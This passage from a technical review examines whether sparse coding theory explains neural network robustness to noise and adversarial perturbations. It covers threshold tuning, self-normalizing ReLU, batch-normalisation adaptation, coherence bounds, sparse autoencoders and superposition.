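| 2 | 56.17 | 63.50 | 74.87 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 34.86 | 43.86 | 61.38 | 0.75 |
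| 4 | 28.23 | 35.84 | 54.77 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 23.45 | 27.92 | 48.84 | 0.94 |
| Average | 44.43 | 50.58 | 64.92 | |

As predicted, the best λ grows with the noise. Even at the mildest noise level, it is about five times the value used in training. Accuracy rises and then falls as λ increases, which fits the expected trade-off: a small λ lets in false atoms, and a large λ loses detail.

Replacing the first layer improved the average by 6.15 percentage points before any adjustment of λ. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment for sparse coding itself, because ResNet-18 and SDNet-18 both ran exactly as trained. Solving basis pursuit more exactly, by running more FISTA iterations, also made SDNet-18 modestly more robust. On ImageNet-C, the equivalent benchmark for the much larger ImageNet dataset, going from two iterations to eight raised its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 29.16 to 30.91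 per cent, while its accuracy on clean images rose by only 0.32 points.

Adjusting λ helps more with some types of noise than others. Dai and colleagues also tested shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor), speckle noise (which is stronger in bright areas) and impulse noise (which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values). Under impulse noise, SDNet-18's accuracy rose from 54.13 per cent with λ = 0.1 to 57.48 per cent after adjustment, a gain of 3.35 points, compared with 14.34 for Gaussian noise. This fits Hou and colleagues' objection to the squared misfit, since impulse noise consists of large outliers.

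Dai and colleagues also tested SDNet-18 against the multi-step attack PGD, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The network classified 0.11 per cent of the images correctly at λ = 0.1 and 35.18 per cent after they tuned λ. But the attack computed its perturbations for the network with λ = 0.1, not for the tuned one. Unlike random noise, an attacker can adapt to a change in λ, and tuning λ gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack of Hou and colleagues.

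### A threshold that scales with the noise

SDNet has to estimate the noise before it can set λ. The square-root lasso, which Belloni and colleagues introduced in statistics, avoids this step by removing the square from the misfit:

minimise ‖x − Dz‖ + λ‖z‖₁.

The difference shows in the condition that keeps an atom out of the code. Let r = x − Dz be the remainder. In ordinary basis pursuit, atom j stays inactive as long as |dⱼᵀr| ≤ λ. When the code has captured the signal, r is mostly noise, so doubling the noise doubles the left-hand side and λ has to double too. In the square-root lasso, the condition is

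|dⱼᵀr| ≤ λ‖r‖.

If the threshold is λ times the length of the input, doubling the noise doubles both the threshold and the largest response to the noise, so the same λ still works. For a patch of 256 pixels, a dictionary of 512 atoms, and noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel, the largest response is about 3.5σ and the noise has length about 16σ, so λ should be about 3.5/16 = 0.22.

*Pivotal Auto-Encoder via Self-Normalizing ReLU* (Goldenstein, Sulam and Romano, 2024) turned this idea into an activation function. An ordinary ReLU layer fits its code z to the atoms' responses Dᵀx using the squared error ‖z − Dᵀx‖². The self-normalizing ReLU removes the square and minimises ‖z − Dᵀx‖ + λ‖z‖₁ over non-negative z. The solution still soft-thresholds the responses, but the threshold is now λ‖z − Dᵀx‖, which depends on the input.

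Suppose one response is 10 and twelve others are pure noise, six equal to 1 and six equal to −1. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 2. The code is then 8 for the first atom and zero for the rest, so z − Dᵀx has length √(2² + 12) = 4, and λ times this length equals the threshold of 2. If the noise doubles to 2 and −2, the threshold doubles to 4, the first coefficient falls to 6 and the others remain zero. A ReLU layer with a fixed threshold of 1.5 would remove the weaker noise, but the stronger noise would activate six false atoms.

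The layer in effect estimates the noise from the responses it discards. This also removes the contrast problem of ordinary thresholding, since halving every response halves the threshold. In an overcomplete dictionary, though, the discarded responses can contain more than noise, because inactive atoms also respond to the active atoms they overlap with. This interference raises the threshold even for a clean input. The main theorems avoid this by assuming that the clean responses Dᵀx are themselves sparse. When Goldenstein and colleagues extend their result to signals of the form x = Dz, the error bound gains a term proportional to kμ times the largest coefficient, much like the term in the bound for ordinary thresholding.

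In a synthetic test with 100 filters and five non-zero coefficients, soft thresholding and the self-normalizing ReLU did about equally well when each used its best λ for every noise level σ. The best λ for soft thresholding rose in proportion to σ, while the best λ for the self-normalizing ReLU stayed constant, as the theory predicts. The advantage of the self-normalizing ReLU is therefore that its λ can be set without knowing the noise level.

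On photographs the benefit was small until the noise was far above the training level. Goldenstein and colleagues trained two denoising networks with one hidden layer at σ = 15 and tested them on stronger noise. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better and a gain of 3 decibels means half the squared error:

| Noise σ | Noisy image | ReLU | Self-normalizing ReLU |
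|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (training level) | 24.61 | 28.47 | 28.65 |
| 25 | 20.17 | 25.89 | 25.93 |
| 35 | 17.25 | 23.49 | 23.48 |
| 50 | 14.15 | 20.58 | 20.69 |
| 75 | 10.63 | 17.07 | 17.62 |
| 120 | 6.55 | 12.99 | 14.57 |

The self-normalizing network's squared error is about 30 per cent lower than with the ReLU at σ = 120, but only 2.5 per cent lower at σ = 50. Most of the loss from unfamiliar noise remains. On the same test photographs, the networks that Janjušević and colleagues trained separately for each noise level reached 31.74 decibels at σ = 15 and 26.35 at σ = 50. The self-normalizing network scores 3.1 decibels lower than they do at its training level and 5.7 lower at σ = 50.

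One possible reason is that the network computes its code in a fixed number of steps. If it stops before reaching the exact solution, its output need not scale with the input as the exact solution does. The algorithm divides the gradient by ‖z − Dᵀx‖, so each gradient step has the same length however large the input is. After one step from zero, doubling the input wouldn't change the output.

### Learning λ and readjusting it on unlabelled images

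In *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each sparse coding layer its own λ and learn it with the other weights. The training loss includes a small penalty on the average absolute coefficient, which pushes λ up, while the label loss pushes it down when a larger λ would remove useful detail. The learned values were generally larger in the later layers.

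After training, Qin and colleagues readjust λ on 100 unlabelled images with the same corruption as the test images and keep the main network weights fixed. For each layer, the adjustment minimises

log R − log(q/(1 + q)),

where q is the new λ divided by the learned one. R is the layer's squared reconstruction error on the noisy images, divided by its error before the adjustment on clean ones. The second term rewards a larger λ, and the first penalises the loss of detail. At the minimum, a further 1 per cent increase in λ would raise the reconstruction error by 1/(1 + q) per cent. Noise adds a large amount to this error that hardly depends on λ, so on noisier images the same increase in λ is a smaller percentage of the total, and λ settles at a higher value. For perpendicular atoms and a fixed support, this makes λ grow roughly as σ to the power ⅔ once it is well above its starting value.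 That is slower than the proportional growth in the theorems.

Qin and colleagues found that λ did rise with severity for all four types of noise. Since the adjustment rewards exactly this behaviour, the rise mainly confirms that it works as designed. The evidence that a larger λ helps comes from the accuracies. These are the averages over the five severities of Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent:

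| Network | As trained | After readjusting λ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.43 | |
| SDNet-18 | 50.58 | 65.26 |
| Qin and colleagues, one sparse coding layer | 51.62 | 66.79 |
| Qin and colleagues, all layers | 53.98 | 68.34 |

Learning λ in training adds only about one point to SDNet-18's accuracy, while readjusting it adds about 15. Unlike Dai and colleagues' method, readjusting λ doesn't require knowing the type of noise, but it does require a sample of images with the same noise.

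As printed in the paper, the update passes λ through SoftPlus, a smoothed ReLU, after every step, which would raise λ from 0.1 to 0.74 in a single step even if the gradient were zero. Qin and colleagues therefore probably ran a different formula. Even if they did use this one, the drift would be the same at every severity, so it can't explain the trend. They also state that more images improve the adjustment for every type of noise, but their accuracy under shot noise falls from 76.95 per cent with 50 images to 72.24 per cent with 100.

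### Batch normalisation as a rival explanation

Batch normalisation turns a unit's response v into γ(v − m)/s + β, where m and s are the responses' mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned constants. With a positive γ, the ReLU that follows is active when

v > m − βs/γ.

If m = 0, γ = 1 and β = −0.5, the threshold is 0.5s. A trained network normally keeps the m and s of its clean training images. Noise increases the spread of the responses, so recomputing m and s on noisy images increases s and raises the threshold. An ordinary network can therefore set its thresholds to the noise level without sparse coding, and a fair test has to separate this effect from the effect of λ.

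Qin and colleagues report that updating only these statistics raises SDNet-18 from 50.58 to 64.91 per cent under Gaussian noise. Readjusting λ in the same network gives 65.26 per cent, 0.35 points more. As they describe it, the adjustment may also include updating the batch normalisation statistics, so an unknown share of the rise to 66.79 per cent in their own network could come from those updates.

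The 64.91 per cent figure is doubtful because it nearly matches the 64.92 per cent that Dai and colleagues had already reported for SDNet-18 with an adjusted λ. The two sets of results differ by at most 0.04 points across all seven combinations of dataset and noise type, which would be very unlikely if the methods were different. Either Qin and colleagues reproduced the earlier results under a different label, or the two experiments were more alike than described.

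Recomputing batch normalization statistics greatly improves ordinary networks' accuracy on corrupted images. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recomputed the statistics of a standard ResNet-18 on 32 unlabelled images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 15 types of corruption, rose from 73.9 to 84.3 per cent. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 48.6 per cent with batches of only eight images. They recommend that every study of corruption benchmarks also report accuracy with updated statistics.

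By that standard, the sparse coding results look modest. *TTN* (2023), which develops a more elaborate form of test-time batch normalisation, reports results equivalent to 85.19 per cent accuracy under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 200 images, and 77.97 per cent when the images arrive one at a time. The best network of Qin and colleagues reaches 68.34 per cent. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it does not suggest that sparse coding is the better way to adapt.

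Testing SDNet-18 with and without the adjustment of λ, and with and without updated statistics, would show how much each contributes. The experiment should also include ResNet-18 with updated statistics, which is missing from both comparisons. Larger models would be worth testing too, because Schneider and colleagues found that the benefit of updating the statistics vanished for networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion images, and the benefit of adjusting λ might also vanish.

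### Blur, weather and sound

Dai et al. and Qin et al. tested four corruptions, all of which disturb individual pixels. The corruption benchmarks also include blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as heavy compression. Dai et al. left these out because penalizing the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction suits additive noise best.

A larger λ is unlikely to help with blur, because blur weakens fine detail instead of adding false detail, and a higher threshold would delete more of the edges that survive. A blurred image may also be easier to reconstruct than a sharp one, in which case a rule based on the remainder would choose a smaller λ. Batch normalisation updates are not limited to noise. *TTN* reports error rates of 7 to 18 per cent for the four types of blur and 9 to 12 per cent for snow, frost and fog.

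Some evidence suggests that sparse coding helps with more than pixel noise. *LCANets* reports significantly higher accuracy than standard networks under various image corruptions, which are those of CIFAR-10-C according to the accompanying slides.

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, trained a dictionary of 784 atoms on the MNIST digits and measured how far the basis pursuit code moves per unit of change in the image. The code was least sensitive to Gaussian noise, more sensitive to a change towards a different image (usually of another digit), and most sensitive to slight elastic warping, which leaves the digit readable. A code for recognising digits should be less sensitive to warping than to a change of image, as the hidden layer of an ordinary ReLU network trained on labels was.

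The code is sensitive to warping because basis pursuit amplifies the difference between two similar active atoms. In the MNIST dictionary, the most similar atoms were often slightly shifted copies of each other, so their difference looked like a small displacement of a stroke. Warping changes an image in these directions, whereas random noise spreads over all directions. The code remained more sensitive to warping than to a change of image at every λ that Luther and Seung tried, so adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this problem.

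For sound, Dibbo and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings of the words "yes", "no" and "stop" and added background noise to the test recordings. The table gives the accuracy in per cent without noise and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, the noisiest condition:

| Network | No added noise | 15 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 92.0 | 69.2 |
| The same, with sparse coding in both convolutional layers | 96.2 | 76.8 |
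| ResNet-18 | 97.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18 with several sparse coding layers | 97.1 | 85.3 |

Sparse coding helped the small network considerably but the larger one hardly at all, and part of the small network's gain was present even without noise. In a separate test, Dibbo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the classifier's input spectral features. The strongest noise lowered the ordinary small network's accuracy from 86.6 to 85.6 per cent and the sparse one's from 95.0 to 90.0 per cent. The sparse network remained more accurate, but its accuracy fell by five times as much.

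## Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

The recovery theorems assume that the atoms overlap little, that few of them are active at once, and that every input has a sparse code in each layer. In the available measurements, trained networks fall well outside these conditions. Sparse coding could still explain how networks handle noise, because the theorems cover the worst case and typical inputs are much easier.

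### The lowest possible coherence

An overcomplete dictionary can't have an arbitrarily small coherence. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) derives the limit from the table of inner products, G = DᵀD. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to p. At most d of them are non-zero, because the atoms have only d dimensions, so their squares add up to at least p²/d. The squared entries of G have the same total. Subtracting the p ones on the diagonal and dividing by the other p(p − 1) entries gives an average squared inner product of at least (p − d)/(d(p − 1)). The largest can't be below the average, so

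μ ≥ √((p − d)/(d(p − 1))).

This is the Welch bound. The next table combines it with the condition for basis pursuit, k < ⅓(1 + 1/μ):

| Dimensions d | Atoms p | Lowest possible μ | Most active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 0.058 | 6 |
| 576 | 1,152 | 0.029 | 11 |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 0.015 | 22 |

A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights. The last row is about the size of a language model's vocabulary. With twice as many atoms as dimensions, the limit on active atoms grows only as the square root of d, so doubling it takes about four times as many dimensions. *Reframing Neural Networks* compares architectures using the deep frame potential, a similar lower bound for a whole network.

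### Measured overlap and activity

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the token embeddings of dozens of open language models, which are the vectors that represent words and word fragments at the input. For each model, Guha computed the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings (their inner product after scaling to unit length) and reported the mean plus two standard deviations. This figure was below 0.1 for one group of mostly larger models and above 0.2 for another group, nearly all of which use the same matrix at the input and the output.

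If 0.09 were the coherence, the theorem would permit four active atoms. The true coherence must be higher, because it depends on the most similar pair, and variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" have similar vectors. A single pair with an inner product of 0.5 would reduce the limit to zero. However, token embeddings aren't a layer's filters, and Guha only hypothesizes that a model's internal features overlap to a similar degree.

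Some of this overlap is probably useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 1986 argument by Hinton and colleagues that if related features have similar vectors, what a network learns about one carries over to the other. Training may therefore favour the coherence that the theorems exclude.

The number of active atoms is also too high. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of ResNet-18's four stages, with eight atoms per dimension. The table compares the average number of active atoms with the most that the theorem could permit for any dictionary of that size:

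| Stage | Dimensions | Most active atoms permitted | Active, clean images | Active, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 6 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 512 | 8 | 62 | 76 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 11 | 73 | 101 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 16 | 126 | 351 |

On clean images, the codes have five to eight times as many active atoms as the limit allows. A different sparsity penalty would change the counts, but it would have to remove most of the active atoms to meet the condition. These limits use the dimensions that Gorton and Lewis give. A standard ResNet-18 is four times narrower, which would lower the limits to between three and eight active atoms.

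A layer's inputs may also vary in far fewer dimensions than the layer has. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) trained fully connected networks with 2,048 units per layer on CIFAR-10. With ordinary weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, 0.5 per cent of the dimensions, or about ten, held 99 per cent of the variation in the third layer's output. The fourth layer's filters can respond to that 99 per cent only through their components in those ten dimensions. For 2,048 atoms in ten dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.32 by the Welch bound, and a higher-order version in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) raises this minimum to 0.36. Either value permits only one active atom.

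### Why typical inputs can be easier

The coherence theorems bound the interference from k atoms by assuming that every overlap has the same sign and the largest size in the dictionary, μ. In a random dictionary, most overlaps are about 1/√d in size and their signs vary, so they partly cancel. For coefficients of size 1, the total interference is then about √(k/d), far less than the worst case of kμ.

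Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turned this observation into a guarantee for the responses Dᵀx. Suppose the atoms are random, no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the support does not depend on the dictionary. Then every response is within t of the true coefficient, with a failure probability of at most q, if

d ≥ (2k/t²) ln(2p/q).

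The required dimension d grows in proportion to k. But a guarantee that covers every possible support at once requires d to grow roughly as k², according to a result by Garg and colleagues that Vompa cites.

With 128,000 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions and coefficients that are all 0 or 1, the coherence is about 0.10, so the worst-case theorem for thresholding allows up to five active atoms. Vompa's formula allows up to 30 with 99 per cent probability, because a threshold can still separate active from inactive responses when errors are below ½. Even this is conservative. In simulations with up to 24 active atoms, a Gaussian approximation predicted the failure rate more closely than the proven bound did.

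The guarantee can also accommodate adversarial noise. Interference comes from the clean input, which the attacker doesn't choose, and noise of length ε can change any response by at most ε. In the example, allowing for adversarial noise of length 0.1 lowers t from 0.5 to 0.4 and the number of active atoms from 30 to 19. The guarantee covers finding the right atoms in one layer and assumes that the atoms are random. In a trained network, features with similar vectors may also tend to occur together, in which case their interference doesn't cancel.

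Certificates based on the encoder gap avoid the question of what is typical, since they measure the slack on the actual input.

### What one-step sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder with a ReLU encoder resembles LISTA without its refinement steps, as Vompa points out. Garg and colleagues showed that adding a ReLU after the linear step does not increase the number of features the encoder can separate. To handle every possible set of k active features, a one-step encoder therefore still needs a dimension that grows roughly as k², while basis pursuit needs one proportional to k log(p/k). With 50 active features, the one-step encoder needs very roughly 50 times as many dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

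On typical inputs the difference is much smaller, because one step also needs only a dimension proportional to k log p. The encoder is most likely to fail on unusual combinations. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July". A model can give "Christmas" and "December" similar vectors because they often occur together, but that similarity doesn't help it read "Christmas" next to "July".

Vompa's alternative, IHT-SAE, adds refinement steps that subtract the current code's reconstruction from the input and then keep only the largest coefficients. It recovers features that a single step misses. The best method depends on how even the coefficients are. In language models, a few coefficients are much larger than the rest, and removing the strongest features one at a time works best. In vision models, the coefficients are more even and the methods differ less. This fits the theory of thresholding, which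 predicts that uneven coefficients are harder to recover.

Even exact sparse coding can return the wrong atoms if a feature needs more than one dimension. In the language model Mistral-7B, the months of the year form a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that a standard sparse autoencoder represented the months mainly with 12 atoms. Two perpendicular atoms can represent any point on a ring, but a code with only one active atom needs 32 to keep the error below 5 per cent of the ring's radius, and neighbouring atoms then have an inner product of 0.995.

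The penalty on ‖z‖₁ encourages this splitting. With two perpendicular atoms, a point midway between them on a ring of radius 1 needs coefficients that add up to 1.41, but it needs a coefficient of only 1 if an atom points at it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such an atom lowers the average loss even when the codes are exact, as long as λ is not too large. Training for sparse codes can therefore raise the dictionary's coherence. Dalili and Mahdavi propose learning a group of atoms for each feature and counting active groups, so that only the overlap between groups matters for recovery.

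### Signals that are sparse at every layer

The multi-layer model usually needs sparse atoms as well as sparse codes. If a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has no zero weights, one active coefficient produces 576 non-zeros in the code of the layer below, where the limit for basis pursuit is at most 11. If several atoms are active, some of these non-zeros could cancel.

Papyan and colleagues constructed signals that obey the model by combining their six-position steps with one specially designed filter per layer. The first filter was a Meyer wavelet, a smooth oscillating pulse, with 29 entries. Each later filter had 20 entries, of which seven were non-zero whole numbers between −8 and 8. They drew such filters at random and kept one with low coherence. Whole numbers matter because overlapping entries from shifted copies of a filter then sum to either exactly zero or at least one unit, while other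 values could leave tiny coefficients that thresholding would miss.

They then set between 20 and 66 of the 100 entries in the deepest code to 1 or −1 and multiplied by the dictionaries, which gave codes of length 600 and 3,600 and a signal of length 21,600. The later dictionaries had such low coherence that the condition for basis pursuit permits 77 active coefficients around each patch. Only seven coefficients can affect a patch, so these signals would have met the condition however dense their codes were.

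Papyan and colleagues consider sparse filters realistic because training often penalises the absolute values of the weights. Cisse and colleagues instead trained their ordinary networks with weight decay, which shrinks weights but seldom makes them exactly zero. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on real images do not meet the theoretical assumptions, because the true model is unknown.

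### Sparse activity in a denoising network

Natural images do seem to have sparse representations in some trained networks. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, studied a UNet that had learned to remove Gaussian noise from ImageNet pictures. A UNet reduces the image's resolution in a series of encoder blocks, processes the result in a middle block, and restores the resolution in decoder blocks. They averaged each channel's output over all positions and measured the sparsity of the resulting vector a with the participation ratio,

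‖a‖₁²/(n‖a‖²),

where n is the number of channels. The ratio is 1 if all channels are equally active and 1/n if only one is active.

The encoder blocks made the representation denser, while the middle and decoder blocks made it sparser. Some of the middle block's 512 channels responded to most images, and others responded to very few, such as pictures of dog faces or regular lattices. As the noise increased, the vector of channel averages in the middle block grew longer but kept nearly the same direction. This pattern fits the principle behind older denoising methods, which transform an image so that the signal concentrates in a few coefficients and the noise spreads over all of them.

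The network developed this sparsity without any training penalty for dense activity, which is good evidence that sparse codes suit natural images. It is weaker evidence for the theorems, because the participation ratio doesn't count non-zeros. The stability result also averages over positions and many noise samples, so individual activations may still change a lot. The study tested only random noise, not adversarial perturbations.

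### Incoherence or smaller norms

Romano and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why Parseval networks are robust. On their account, training pushes the filters towards being perpendicular, which makes the dictionary less coherent and so more tolerant of noise. Cisse and colleagues justified the method by its limit on each layer's spectral norm, the most that the layer can stretch an input. This limit keeps noise from growing from layer to layer.

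After each training step, they update the weights by

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

where β is small. This moves all the stretching factors of W towards 1. If a layer has no more filters than inputs, the filters become perpendicular, so the coherence and the spectral norm fall together. In an overcomplete layer the two can separate. Suppose a dictionary contains every coordinate direction twice, with each atom scaled to length 1/√2. All its stretching factors are exactly 1, so the update leaves it unchanged, but its coherence after rescaling is also 1, the highest possible.

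Cisse and colleagues also changed the layers that add several inputs together, as in residual networks. These layers take a weighted average instead of a sum, which limits the growth of noise without affecting the overlap between filters. The table gives the accuracy under FGSM without adversarial training, in per cent:

| Dataset and noise (share of the image's length) | Ordinary network | Perpendicular filters | Perpendicular filters and averaging |
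|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 76.6 | 78.8 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.2% | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 44.6 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 2.2% | 34.5 | 33.0 | 41.2 |

At the larger noise level, perpendicular filters alone made both networks less accurate, and only the version with averaging improved on the ordinary network. This suggests that limiting how much each layer can amplify noise matters more than incoherence. On the SVHN house numbers, however, averaging made little difference and slightly reduced accuracy at most noise levels. All the attacks were single-step, so the gains might not hold against multi-step attacks such as PGD.

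Small weights alone don't explain the results either. Fully connected networks trained with the Parseval method were consistently more robust than those trained with weight decay, which doesn't directly limit the spectral norm. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (Qian, 2018) also limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, but it constrains the weights less and includes Parseval layers as a special case. To isolate the effect of incoherence, an experiment would have to vary the overlap between filters while keeping every layer's spectral norm fixed.

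### Superposition and adversarial examples

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) write the readout of feature j as its own activation plus every other feature's activation multiplied by that feature's overlap with j. A ReLU layer's response to a clean input has the same form, so these added terms are the same interference that coherence bounds.

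An attacker can combine many small overlaps. Suppose a network compresses 100 feature values into 20 dimensions, with directions spread as evenly as possible. The squared overlaps of a target feature's direction with all 100 directions, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. If the attacker changes every feature value in proportion to its direction's overlap with the target's, the target's readout changes by the length of the perturbation multiplied by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24, compared with a factor of 1 if the directions were perpendicular.

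Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks of this size to reconstruct their inputs. The networks packed more features into each dimension when the features were sparser, and they generally became more vulnerable as they did so. The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the features' arrangement matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

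The evidence from ResNet-18 is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately at the same sparsity, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, and Stevinson and colleagues associate fewer dimensions with more interference.

Stevinson and colleagues first used a synthetic task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network had to compress the input before choosing a class. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements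 of features. The transfer rate rose from 5 per cent when the inputs were independent to 98 per cent when correlations in the data fixed the arrangement.

They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier and measured the overlap between the classifier's weight vectors for different classes. On CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine was 0.61 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.12 when it had ten. They used these overlaps to predict how each attack would affect the scores of classes other than its source and target. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 in two dimensions, but only 0.16 in ten. In transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

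These correlations show that attacks follow the overlaps when dimensions are scarce, but not how much of a network's vulnerability comes from overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse, and networks trained for accuracy use them. This explanation doesn't depend on interference. They perturbed training images towards wrong classes and labelled the images with those classes. Networks trained on these apparently mislabelled images still learned to classify normal images, so the perturbations must have contained useful information.

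If this account is right, a network can recover the code perfectly and still not be robust to noise. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular atoms. The first has a coefficient of 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label for 90 per cent of images. The second has a coefficient of 0.05 or −0.05, and its sign always matches. A classifier that reads only the second coefficient makes no errors on clean images, but noise slightly longer than 0.05 in the right direction reverses its answer, even though the coherence is zero and the atoms do not interfere. With λ = 0.05, basis pursuit would set the second coefficient to zero, and a classifier that then used the first would be right only 90 per cent of the time.

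The sparse coding bounds already account for fragile features, because the noise they permit is proportional to the margin, and fragile features make the margin small. Overlap between atoms makes the code change more in response to noise, so fragile features and overlap can both contribute to the same adversarial example.

Supporters of the superposition account reply that fragility can come from the network instead of the data. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Their synthetic task supports this, because all the evidence counts equally towards the label and the attacks still disappear when the network has enough dimensions. Gorton and Lewis similarly argue that a network can learn from the mislabelled training set because the perturbations activate combinations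 of useful features that interfere with one another.

Neither reply shows that real images lack fragile features. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to change the overlap in a real network without changing which features the network uses. Gorton and Lewis note that they have no method for controlling superposition in real models.
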